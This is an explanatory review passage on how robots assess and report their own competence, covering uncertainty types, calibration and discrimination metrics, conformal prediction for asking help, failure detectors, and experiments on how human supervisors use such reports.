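For these two tests, the researchers simulated the trusted solver directly. They also trained a surrogate, made of two neural networks, on 341 randomly generated road networks, and used it to examine how the comparison changed with the truck's reliability. When the truck moved in its chosen direction only a quarter of the time, a planner that looked 3 moves ahead slightly outperformed the trusted solver, which looked 8 ahead. The trusted solver was slightly better when the truck did so three quarters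 of the time. "Trusted" therefore only means that engineers chose the solver as a reference, and a planner can score 1 and still perform poorly if the reference is also poor in those conditions.

The surrogate predicts only a mean and standard deviation. The truck's rewards often form two clusters, one for arrivals and one for captures, and a bell curve fits them poorly. The researchers acknowledge this but judge that the approximation often keeps enough of the useful information.

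### A simulated aircraft in calm and windy weather

In the road-network studies, engineers wrote the planner's model. In the 2025 study, Conlon and colleagues applied generalized outcome assessment to a small fixed-wing aircraft that had to learn how it flies. They simulated 40,000 one-minute flights with random control movements in the physics simulator Gazebo, then used the data to train a neural network to predict changes in the aircraft's position, speed and battery level ten seconds ahead. Every second, the aircraft's planner used this network, called a learned world model, to compare possible sequences of control movements, then carried out the first step of the best one.

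The mission was to visit as many of six targets as possible in 60 seconds while avoiding crashes and saving battery. Passing within 25 metres of a target counted as a visit. The researchers simulated 25 flights in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of 7.07 metres per second (about 25 km/h).

| Outcome | Calm air | Wind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battery left at the end | 52% on average (standard deviation 23) | 27% (23) |
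| Time to first target | 17 seconds (4) | 16 seconds (8) |
| Targets visited | almost always 3 | 2.5 (1), ranging from 0 to 4 |

They then computed a score for every possible minimum. For four questions a supervisor might ask, the reports would be:

| Question | Calm air | Wind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will at least 40% of the battery remain? | very good | very bad |
| Will it reach a target within 20 seconds? | very good | very good |
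| Will it visit at least 3 targets? | very good | fair |
| Will it visit at least 4 targets? | very bad | very bad |

The separate scores are more useful than the overall result that the aircraft does worse in wind, which Conlon and colleagues concede any drone pilot could have predicted. A supervisor who needs a quick look at one target can send the aircraft whether or not it is windy, but one who needs three targets should hesitate in wind.

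The labels for the battery scores can also suggest more certainty than the probabilities support. If the final battery levels roughly follow a bell curve, the calm-air mean of 52% and standard deviation of 23 give about a 70% chance of finishing with at least 40%. The formula gives a score of about 0.59, which is labeled "very good". In wind, the chance is about 29% and the score is about −0.59, which is labeled "very bad". A supervisor who took these labels to mean near-certainty would be overconfident in calm air and too pessimistic in wind.

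The timing result needs some caution too. The scale ranks times from 0 to 60 seconds and has no value for a flight that never reaches a target, though the predictions for windy weather included that possibility. Leaving such flights out would make the aircraft look more dependable than it is, while counting them as 60 seconds would treat a failure as a late arrival.

The paper is inconsistent about where the 25 flights took place. Its diagram of the method shows them in the learned world model, but its description of the experiment places them in Gazebo, with the learned model used only for planning. Flights in Gazebo would show how the learned model's errors affect the aircraft's performance. If the flights took place in the learned model, the same errors would affect both the plan and the prediction, and the scores could be too high without anyone noticing. The study also did not compute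 solver quality, so the low scores in wind could partly reflect a planner that plans poorly in wind, and a better one might visit three targets in the same weather.

Simulating the 25 flights took about 46.7 seconds on a laptop, and analysing them took about half a millisecond. Once the flights have been simulated, the supervisor can change her minimum or ask about a different outcome and get an answer immediately. Simulating more flights would take longer, but with only 25, chance can change the report. The aircraft described earlier, which visits no targets 30% of the time and three otherwise, has a true score of −0.13. About 9% of batches of 25 flights would have four or fewer failures by chance, giving a report of "good". About 19% would have ten or more, giving a report of "bad" or worse.

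A 47-second wait for a new report hardly matters before take-off, but it would take up most of a one-minute flight. A ground robot can stop while it recalculates, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. Conlon and colleagues cite McGinley's work on reusing earlier simulations to save time, but they doubt that it will transfer easily to aircraft, because a change in the weather or the mission can make those simulations invalid.

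## When a robot's report of its competence is wrong

A robot that predicts its success by simulating the mission depends on its simulator being accurate. If the convoy vehicle's map lacks a new barrier across the exit road, every simulated run may reach the exit, and the vehicle will report very high confidence and then get stuck. Running more simulations doesn't help, because the barrier is missing from all of them.

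Researchers distinguish randomness in a task (aleatoric uncertainty) from the robot's ignorance about it (epistemic uncertainty). Randomness remains however much data the robot collects. Travel times on a wet road, for example, vary from trip to trip, and a vehicle that reports a 60% chance of arriving in time is accurate if it does so on 60% of such trips. Ignorance shrinks with more data, as when a drone that has flown only in calm air learns about wind by flying in it.

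The missing barrier is an error in the model, and a thousand more trips recorded before the barrier went up would not reveal it. More data also won't fix a planner that stops searching too early. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, count modelling errors as a source of ignorance. Separating these errors from a lack of data is useful because a robot can often detect that it has too little data, while a modelling error may not show up in its estimates.

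### Scoring a robot's reports

To measure calibration, engineers sort a robot's reports into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average report in each bin with how often the robot succeeded. The expected calibration error is the average gap,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_i \alpha_i\,|A_i-B_i|,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of reports in bin $i$, $A_i$ is their average and $B_i$ is the proportion of successes.

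Discrimination is how well a robot's reports separate its successes from its failures. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher report than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) recommend measuring both discrimination and calibration, because a model can separate outcomes perfectly and still be badly calibrated.

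The earlier drone succeeds 90% of the time in calm air and 50% in wind, and its supervisor succeeds 65% of the time by hand. The table compares three ways the drone might report its chance of success, assuming she takes the reports at face value. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better.

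| Report | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score | Team success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 90% in calm air, 50% in wind | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 77.5% |
| 99% in calm air, 80% in wind | 19.5 points | 0.74 | 0.22 | 70% |

In the last row, the report is 9 points too high on half the flights and 30 points too high on the other half, which averages 19.5. For the AUC, 100 flights produce 70 successes and 30 failures, or 2,100 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher report in 1,125 pairs and the same report in 850. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (1,125 + 425)/2,100, or 0.74. A drone with perfect weather information can't get a higher AUC in this example, because the remaining variation is random.

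Engineers can easily repair the overconfident drone by relabelling its "99%" as 90% and its "80%" as 50%. Relabelling won't help the drone that always reports 70%, because it gives the same report whether it is about to succeed or fail.

### Separating randomness from ignorance

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder and Draper trained world models to predict a range of possible futures. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) describes a model that learned from random movements, so engineers could later use it to forecast different tasks. On a simulated arm that pushes a ball to a target, its average Brier score was 0.088 (lower is better), compared with 0.162 for a model that predicted a single future and 0.199 for one that assumed a bell curve at each step and had no memory. The forecasts could support statements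 such as "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". The researchers acknowledged that the model captured only randomness.

Their next step was an ensemble, a set of models that engineers train separately on the same task. If the models agree that success is a coin toss, the uncertainty is randomness. If half of them predict certain success and half certain failure, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement reflects ignorance. The researchers measure both with entropy $H$, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty:

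$$\text{ignorance}=H(\text{average forecast})-\text{average }H(\text{each forecast}).$$

The second term on the right is the randomness. In the coin-toss case, ignorance is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and when the models disagree completely it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. But an ensemble can miss an error that all its models share. If they all wrongly predict certain success because none of them includes the barrier, ignorance and randomness are both zero.

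In a preliminary test, Acharya and colleagues compared the ball-pushing arm under normal conditions, with random noise in its movements, and from starting states outside the training range.

| Condition | Randomness (bits) | Ignorance (bits) | Forecast success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Noisy movements | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| Unfamiliar starting states | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

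A supervisor who saw only the last column would prefer the unfamiliar task, about which the models have the least information, to the noisy one. The paper gives no actual success rates, so the 84.3% could be accurate or badly wrong. The supervisor should at least see the ignorance figure beside it.

When a model learns to estimate randomness from scarce data, its estimate can include uncertainty caused by the lack of data. Adding an ensemble's estimate of that uncertainty then counts it twice. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, try to avoid this by training an ensemble first. They repeatedly pick one of its models, subtract its forecast from what happened, and train a second model on the differences. They then make forecasts by adding the second model's output to the ensemble's.

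They tested this on 250 scenarios for the arm and 250 for a simulated drone carrying a payload of unknown weight. On the arm, the new method had Brier scores of 0.072 with ample data and 0.061 with a tenth as much, compared with 0.391 and 0.439 for their earlier type of model. On the drone, the new method scored 0.190 and 0.245, compared with 0.272 and 0.327.

A forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25. The older models therefore did worse than constant guessing, and the new method barely beat it on the drone when data were scarce. What counts as random also depends on what the model includes. The payload's weight counts as random here because the model has no input for it, but measuring it with a scale would remove that uncertainty.

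### Recomputing when predictions fail

A robot can also look for model errors during the mission by comparing its predictions with what it observes. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, call their method event-triggered generalized outcome assessment. Before setting off, the robot simulates the mission, stores the predicted states and reports its outcome score. At each step, it compares the observed state with the stored prediction using the surprise index,

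$$SI(e)=\int_{p(x)<p(e)}p(x)\,dx,$$

which is the total probability of everything the model rated less likely than the observation $e$. It runs from 0 for the most surprising observations to 1 for the least. The robot calculates the index for each quantity it monitors and takes the lowest. If that falls below a trigger, which Conlon and colleagues set at 0.05, it simulates the rest of the mission from its current state and issues a new report.

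Suppose a convoy vehicle's model predicts that the vehicle will be 100 metres along the road after 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the vehicle is at 92 metres, the index is 0.11 and it keeps its old report. At 88 metres, the index is 0.016 and the vehicle recomputes. A trigger of 0.05 also causes false alarms, because the index will fall below 0.05 on 5% of checks even if the model is perfect. A vehicle that checks its position every second would recompute unnecessarily about three times a minute.

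Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery robot that chose among three destinations on a map with craters and dust, always heading for the one with the highest score. Over 100 attempts per condition, robots that repeated their self-assessment made no more deliveries than robots that assessed themselves once, as long as the map stayed accurate. When the obstacles moved after ten steps, the robots that reassessed themselves made significantly more deliveries. Their confidence also rose when obstacles disappeared. Without that update, a supervisor may keep controlling a robot that could operate without her.

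A later article, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, tested seven triggers from 0, which never causes a new assessment, to 1, which causes one at almost every check. A simulated robot had to reach a goal within 60 seconds of driving, but its model lacked a rough patch and a wall across the route. Higher triggers kept the report more up to date (the correlation between trigger and error was −0.75) but used more computing time (a correlation of 0.86). Each surprise check took about 0.003 seconds, while each new assessment took about 46 seconds because it ran ten detailed simulations.

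The next experiment used a real wheeled robot that drove over sandbags or met a cardboard box. The surprise check gave significantly lower values when the model did not include the obstacle than when it included the sandbags. The first author played the supervisor in a final demonstration, which shows how someone might use the reports but does not test whether they improve an ordinary supervisor's decisions.

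The trigger experiment measured error against the robot's own assessment, recomputed at every step, not against whether the robot reached the goal. It therefore shows that occasional updates can match constant ones, but both could be wrong. Detecting a surprise also doesn't repair the model. These robots could sense the obstacle and add it to their simulator, and tags on the obstacles helped the physical robot. A vehicle whose wheels slip for a reason its simulator cannot represent would recompute its assessment and could get much the same wrong answer.

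### Assessing the assessment

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich train another model to predict when the robot's self-assessment is wrong. In their first-level assessment, designers list the assumptions behind the robot's decision-making and write checkers that track whether each holds. The robot compares the checkers' readings with similar past cases and estimates its probability of success. It predicts success if that probability is above 50% and failure otherwise.

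The second-level assessment estimates the probability that this prediction is correct from four features: how far the current readings are from the nearest training cases, how confident the first-level prediction is, the cost so far as a share of the predicted final cost, and how much of the task is complete. A confident prediction late in a familiar task should be more likely to be right.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot driving to its charger and a real Sawyer arm arranging blocks. They also gave the first-level model the extra data that the second-level model had used, to check whether the data alone explained the gains.

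| Method | Navigation: calibration error | Navigation: AUC | Blocks: calibration error | Blocks: AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-level | 9.2% | 0.916 | 24.4% | 0.774 |
| First-level with extra data | 3.9% | 0.985 | 17.1% | 0.886 |
| Second-level | 0.7% | 0.939 | 2.6% | 0.948 |

The calibration gains are large, but standard relabelling methods achieved about the same, and one of them also cut the error on navigation to 0.7%. Relabelling hardly changes AUC, but the AUC gains are still hard to read as an advantage over it because the AUCs at the two levels measure different things. The first-level AUC measures how well the robot separates successes from failures, and the second-level AUC measures how well it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

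Judging whether a robot's prediction is correct can be much easier than predicting whether the robot will succeed. Suppose half the predictions come late in the task and are always right, while half come early and are right half the time. A model that uses only how much of the task is complete gets an AUC of 0.83 for identifying correct predictions, even though it has no information of its own about whether the robot will succeed. A fair comparison between the robot's prediction (the first level) and the estimate of whether that prediction is correct (the second level) would convert both into a probability of success. If the robot predicts failure and the second level gives that prediction a 95% chance of being correct, the chance of success is 5%. Cao and colleagues leave combining the two levels to future work.

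### When a language model should ask for help

Some newer robots plan with a large language model, which can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when the robot should ask a person for help. This statistical method turns the model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one.

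Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model writes up to four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. Engineers have collected 99 similar scenarios with known correct answers and, for each, recorded 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. If they want 85% coverage, they take the 85th smallest of these scores. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, it keeps both and asks which one the person meant. If only one option remains, it acts.

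This works even if the model's probabilities are poor. A new scenario from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is an 85% chance that its score is among the lowest 85 and the robot keeps the correct option. With a worse model, the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5 in a test that did not involve running the robot, plans still met the 85% target, but the rate of asking rose from 67% to 86%.

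The exact guarantee allows for the possibility that the calibration set is unrepresentative. With 400 labelled scenarios, there is a 99% chance of getting a set for which the robot completes at least the target share of new scenarios. To guarantee 85% at that confidence level, engineers have to calibrate for about 89%. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate using the correct option's lowest probability at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

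The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, that the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers correctly. In the kitchen experiment, the target was 85% and the plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Without help, the plans were right 62% of the time and the robot completed 51% of the tasks. In a sorting task with a 75% target, the robot completed 74% of trials, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of them.

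Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee is an average over all scenarios, including those where the robot asks for help. The supervisor may care more about how often the robot is wrong when it doesn't ask. The kitchen robot acted without asking in 33% of trials, and 13% of all its plans were wrong. If every wrong plan came from a trial where it didn't ask, it would have been wrong in 39% of those trials and still have met its target. The published averages don't show how many of the wrong plans came from those trials.

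### Detecting failure in learned robot policies

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, so they have no short list of options to narrow down. Failure detectors for these models instead calculate a score throughout the task and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. According to *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a good detector should raise few alarms on successful runs and raise them early on failing ones.

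*SAFE* (2025) reports that the models' internal features contain information about success and failure that carries over between tasks. Its detector learns from successful and failed runs and predicts failure on tasks it has not seen. Like several later detectors, it uses conformal prediction to set its threshold. *FailureSpot* (2026), for example, uses successful runs of familiar tasks to build a threshold that varies over time.

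A threshold set using only successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that produced random numbers could meet a 5% limit on false alarms while missing 95% of failures. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore choose a threshold that meets targets for both false alarms and early detection. An alarm counts as early if it comes no later than the moment the robot makes an obvious mistake or gets so stuck that someone has to step in.

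They also train the detector only on the part of a failed run before the failure, because it might otherwise learn to recognise failures that have already happened, such as a cup on the floor. On unseen tasks, this detector improved a combined measure of early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative. Their data cover 3,180 runs across 228 tasks in simulation and 8 on real robots.

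On familiar tasks, both targets held in every run in which the procedure certified a threshold, compared with 57–71% for the alternatives. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of certified runs, compared with 0–21% for the alternatives. (In the abstract, the 86% applies to both targets, but in the detailed summary it applies only to false alarms.) The procedure is clearly better than the alternatives, but a guarantee that can fail more than half the time on new tasks gives little protection where the supervisor most needs it.

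Even when the targets are valid, how seriously a person should take an alarm depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successes. If the robot fails half the time, 89% of alarms are real, but if it fails only 5% of the time, 30% are. Podolinsky and colleagues supplement their targets with a bound on the share of alarms that are real.

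The alarm also has to lead to a useful response. *RESCUE* (2026) argues for testing monitors together with the interventions they trigger, not on prediction alone. An alarm two seconds before a robot drops a glass comes too late if the supervisor needs five seconds to take over. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp, so that the robot can choose a correction. They report that this improved task success in experiments on real robots.

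### Does a guarantee turn a report into hard assurance?

Ren and colleagues' guarantee meets the requirements for a hard assurance. Its specification is that the robot keeps the correct option in at least 85% of scenarios, its assumptions are explicit, and its evidence is a theorem plus 400 labelled examples. Engineers could put it in a safety case. However, the guarantee applies to the rule for deciding when to ask, not to any particular question. A question such as "Which bowl?" is a soft assurance, and the theorem does not cover how it affects the person's trust.

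Like the earlier braking proof, the guarantee holds only while its assumptions do. It assumes that today's tasks resemble the calibration tasks. No single sensor can show whether they do, though a surprise check might catch some differences.

The hard guarantee also depends on the soft part of the assurance, because it assumes that the person answers the robot's questions correctly. The kitchen robot asked for help on 67% of tasks. If a supervisor who was tired of its questions answered one in ten incorrectly, the share of correct plans would fall from 87% to about 80%, below the 85% target. Ren and colleagues assumed faithful help in their experiments and suggest modelling human error in future work. Until someone does, a safety case that uses the guarantee needs separate evidence of how accurately supervisors answer when the robot asks that often.

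## What supervisors do with a robot's report

An accurate warning helps a supervisor only if it changes what she does. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton et al., 2022) divides the exchange into four stages: the robot assesses its proficiency, the robot communicates the result, the human forms an understanding of it, and the robot perceives the human's intentions, values and assessments. The robot can communicate a correct assessment poorly, or the supervisor can misunderstand it. Even if she understands it, she may not act on it.

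These losses multiply. In the earlier drone example, a perfect wind warning raises team success from 70% to 77.5% if the supervisor flies by hand after every warning. Suppose she notices four in five warnings, understands four in five of those, and acts on four in five of the ones she understands. She flies by hand on only about half of the windy flights, and the team succeeds 73.8% of the time.

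### Approving or cancelling a delivery

Israelsen and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Israelsen in which 255 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, acted as supervisors. They saw randomly generated maps of the doughnut-truck problem and decided once per mission whether to authorize or cancel the delivery. Some saw a report of the truck's outcome assessment, its solver quality or both, translated into words, and a control group saw neither. Participants earned money for approved deliveries that arrived. They paid a heavy penalty for approving a delivery that ended in capture and a light penalty for cancelling one.

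Supervisors who saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. They also reported slightly more trust in the planner.

Completed deliveries alone are a poor measure of a supervisor's judgement. Suppose the truck would get through on 12 of 20 maps. A supervisor who approves all 20 completes 12 deliveries and loses 8 trucks, while one who approves 11 good maps and 1 bad one completes 11 deliveries and loses 1 truck. In their 2025 aircraft article, Conlon and colleagues say the experiment showed that reports made supervisors better at both assigning and rejecting tasks. If so, supervisors did not get the extra deliveries by approving everything.

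Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a sign of reasonable calibration. The deliveries were difficult, and a large rise might have meant that the mere presence of a report reassured people. That is plausible, but a small rise could also mean that most people thought only about the truck when they answered the trust questions. Comparing each person's trust on easy and hard maps would help distinguish these explanations. A good report should raise trust on the easy maps and lower it on the hard ones, so the average might not change at all.

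### Taking the controls during a task

Under variable autonomy, control can shift between the robot and the human during a task, so the supervisor has more choices than yes or no. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 online participants guide a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Participants could switch between driving the robot and letting it drive itself, or abort the task. They could see only the parts of the map that were near the robot or that it had already visited. Driving into a crater ended the task. Debris could throw the robot into a neighbouring square, but only while it was driving itself.

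The researchers randomly assigned each participant to robots that drove well or robots that chose their moves at random half the time. They also assigned the type of report, informed or random. A typical report was "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The label in an informed report came from 100 simulated runs, while the label in a random report was chosen at random from five, ranging from "very bad" to "very good". Everyone also did a set of tasks with no report.

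Participants started each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Letting the robot drive all the way therefore left them, on average, with 5 points times its chance of success. Aborting left 2, so it was the better of the two when that chance was below 40%. Driving 30 moves by hand also left 2 points, so manual control was attractive mainly for short, dangerous stretches.

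The instructions described "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, which would make automatic driving worth about 2.5 points. Someone who believed the labels should therefore have relied on the robot at "fair" or better and intervened at "bad" or worse. To see what people did, the researchers compared the number of moves the robot made, $a_R$, with the number the human made, $a_H$:

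$$\text{control proportion}=\frac{a_R-a_H}{a_R+a_H}.$$

This measure is 1 if the robot does all the driving, −1 if the human does, and 0.6 if the robot makes 24 of 30 moves. People did significantly more of the driving when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than with the other three labels, so their behaviour changed about where it should have under the bonus rules.

That comparison pools informed and random reports. The random reports are evidence that the labels themselves influenced people, because a randomly chosen label is unrelated to the route's difficulty. Conlon and colleagues also observed that participants tended to follow a report whether or not it was accurate, which can lead to worse results. In the drone example, a supervisor who obeys random warnings, and so flies by hand half the time regardless of the weather, succeeds 67.5% of the time, compared with 70% if she ignores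 them.

Teams failed on significantly fewer tasks with informed reports than with no report. The paper gives an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), but the published test statistic and number of tasks imply about 0.15. Either way, the effect was smaller than that of good driving (0.35 in the paper).

Supervisors also aborted more often when they had a report, so at least some of the avoided failures may have been aborted missions rather than successes. Under the bonus rules, an abort gains 2 points if it replaces a failure and loses 3 if it replaces a successful automatic run, so aborting gains points overall only if more than 60% of the aborted runs would have failed. A rescue team might welcome the extra aborts if it can send another robot tomorrow, but perhaps not if it has only one chance to reach a survivor.

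Participants stated their trust by rating the robot's reliability and capability after each set of four tasks. Informed reports raised both ratings slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.25 for reliability and 0.06 for capability). The abstract still lists "small increases in self-reported trust" among the results. Robots that drove well scored at least one standard deviation higher on both ratings (d = 1.0 and 1.13).

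Even those p-values are probably too low. One rating per person per set would give about 230 ratings for this comparison, but the tests have 599 degrees of freedom, which cannot exceed the number of ratings. Each person's answers therefore seem to have been counted several times, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. The tests of task outcomes have a similar weakness because they treat several tasks by the same person as independent.

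Conlon and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire was partly to blame. Its questions were about performance, and participants may have rated the robot's driving without considering its reports. A single score cannot show that a robot that drives badly but always warns of it deserves little trust as a driver and a lot as a source of information.

The experiment may also have understated the effect of accurate reports. The paper describes simulations that followed the robot's best driving policy and mentions no separate ones for the robots that drove randomly half the time. If those robots used the same simulations, their "informed" reports were too optimistic.

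Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) also report an online navigation study in *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*. They conclude that the robot's reports helped operators understand when to rely on it, which led to better performance, informed choices of autonomy level and increased trust. The claim about trust is stronger than the other paper's results support. The agreement on performance is less persuasive than a replication by another group would be, because the same team ran both studies in the same year with similar tasks.

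### Reports that change during the task

A report issued before departure can go out of date, so it matters whether people can use one that keeps changing. Some of the best evidence that they can comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a decision aid that helps pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots flew approaches in a motion-based simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

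The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite corrections. Their estimates of the aid's accuracy were better too, so in this experiment beliefs, choices and results improved together. However, the pilots were experts, and unlike a remote supervisor, they were sitting in the simulated aircraft and could feel how it responded.

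Evidence for updated reports from mobile robots is much more limited. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* includes ten demonstration runs in which a cardboard box blocked a wheeled robot's path. The robot stopped, ran a new assessment and reported "very bad confidence" in reaching the goal within 100 seconds. The supervisor drove it round the box and returned control. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished by itself.

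The supervisor was the article's first author and had telemetry showing the robot's position, so he might have taken over without any report. According to the article, full studies with human participants are still needed. Israelsen and colleagues nevertheless cite it among the participant studies with similar findings, which makes the evidence look broader than it is.

| Study | Beliefs or stated trust | Reliance or task choice | Result |
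| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliveries, 255 online participants | Slightly more trust with both reports | Better decisions about which tasks to assign | More deliveries completed |
| Crater grid, 155 online participants | No significant change | More human driving after "bad" or "very bad" | Fewer failures, more aborts |
| Aircraft icing, 30 instructor pilots | More accurate estimates of the aid's accuracy | More willing to reverse a failing response | Fewer stalls |
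| Blocked path, one author, 10 runs | Not measured | Took over and gave back control as the reports changed | Robot reached the goal |

In the crater experiment, behaviour and results changed without a clear change in trust. Behaviour also changed without a clear change in trust in Desai and colleagues' 2013 experiment. An evaluation that relied on a trust questionnaire would have missed the benefit in both experiments.

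### How a correct report can fail

**Workload.** More information does not always overload people. In the delivery experiment, people with two reports did better than people with one, though they had only one truck to consider and one decision to make. A supervisor who spends ten seconds a minute reading reports from each of six robots has no time left for anything else. Desai and colleagues found that feedback increased workload even with a single robot.

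One remedy is to interrupt the supervisor only when a change would affect her decision. If she succeeds 65% of the time by hand, she doesn't need an alert when the drone's chance of success falls from 90% to 80%, but she does when it falls to 60%. The event-triggered article also suggests that a supervisor respond to a report of "fair" by watching more closely rather than taking over.

**Wording.** None of the robot experiments in the table compared words with numbers. One problem with words is that researchers have attached them to different scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, a score of 0.6 was "good" in the crater experiment and would be "very good" in the 2025 aircraft study. A supervisor who moved from one robot to the other would have to relearn what the words mean, and might not realize it.

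"Bad confidence" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the robot expects to fail, in which case the supervisor should take over or cancel, or that it doesn't know what will happen, in which case a short test drive might be enough. Reporting frequencies avoids the first problem, but it can make a badly modelled forecast look precise.

Whether a supervisor should respond to an alarm depends on how often alarms are real and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Under the crater experiment's bonus rules, aborting is the better choice only when more than 60% of alarms are real. Only 30% of the earlier detector's alarms were real, so an ideal player who could only continue or abort would ignore all of them. If a needless stop instead loses 1 point and ignoring a real alarm loses 20, the supervisor should respond whenever more than about 5% of alarms are real.

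In the second case, she should respond to every alarm even though seven in ten are false, which is hard to keep doing. Designers can reduce the number of alarms by making the trigger less sensitive, but the robot will then react later to real changes. The event-triggered article suggests a sensitive trigger for a Mars rover and a less sensitive one for a food delivery robot, which would otherwise keep stopping to reassess itself.

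A supervisor weighs each report against what she has already seen the robot do. Suppose she has watched a drone complete 20 flights in calm air, and before a windy flight it reports a 40% chance of success. If she treats the report as equivalent to five more flights, two of them successful, she estimates the chance at 22 out of 25, or 88%, and lets the drone fly. Her arithmetic is reasonable, but flights in calm air are weak evidence of how the drone will perform in wind. A report that also gave the reason ("I have rarely flown in wind this strong") would help her see why she should discount the earlier flights.

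This might have affected the crater experiment, because every participant practised with a robot that drove well, including those whose later robots did not. Some people kept using automatic control after "bad" and "very bad" reports, though much less often, and Conlon and colleagues suggest a possible bias towards automation. The good practice run could have contributed to this, as could the bonus rules, since participants paid for every move they made by hand. It was also sensible to let the robot drive the clear stretches of a route that was dangerous overall, and the control proportion does not distinguish that from overtrust.

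**Implicit cues.** Participants in the crater experiment saw only a simple map, a moving robot and a one-sentence report, but the quality of the driving still affected their stated trust far more than the report did. A real robot's appearance, sound and way of moving are further cues. If it moves without hesitation towards ground that it has just rated "bad", the supervisor may believe the movement rather than the rating. A designer can reduce this conflict by making the robot slow down when its confidence is low.

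### What a trial with trained operators would have to show

The online experiments tested the reports under unusually good conditions. Participants passed a short quiz on the instructions before they started. In the crater experiment, each person did about eight short tasks after training. The researchers also set the minimum acceptable reward, so participants didn't have to decide what counted as success. In the field, a supervisor who sets the wrong minimum can get a report that is accurate for that minimum but doesn't address the result she cares about.

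Most importantly, the simulator that produced the informed reports modeled the same simple grid the robot then drove in. A field robot's simulator will sometimes leave out whatever ends up stopping the robot. Participants readily followed the reports, which helped when the reports were informative but would be harmful if the simulator were faulty.

Trained operators may be better at spotting a report that makes no sense, or more likely to dismiss a correct one because they trust their own judgement. NIU (2023), a monograph from National Intelligence University in the United States, identifies two influences on the decisions of people who work with an AI adviser: whether they consider themselves experts on the subject, and the format in which the adviser presents its recommendations. A robot trial should therefore record how expert the operators think they are, as well as how much training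 they have had.

The operators should use robots they already know, on missions long enough for conditions to change. On randomly chosen missions they would see the robot's reports, and on the others they would have only their usual instruments and operating limits, since a report has to improve on those limits. Manual control should be better on some missions and the robot on others. Otherwise a report that just made everyone more cautious, or less, could look like a success.

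Measuring only mission success would make the trial very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 77.5%, researchers would need about 540 flights with reports and 540 without. Changes in operators' choices are much easier to detect. If reports cut the share of windy flights on which operators rely on the drone from 90% to 50%, about 20 windy flights in each group would usually be enough. Both numbers should be higher because flights by the same operator resemble each other, but the difference would remain large. Researchers could measure the operators' choices directly and use separate tests of the drone and of manual flying to determine which choices were right.

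On some missions, the researchers could ask supervisors to decide before seeing the robot's report and again afterwards. They could then measure how often the report changed a decision and whether the new decision was better. They should not do this on every mission, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it.

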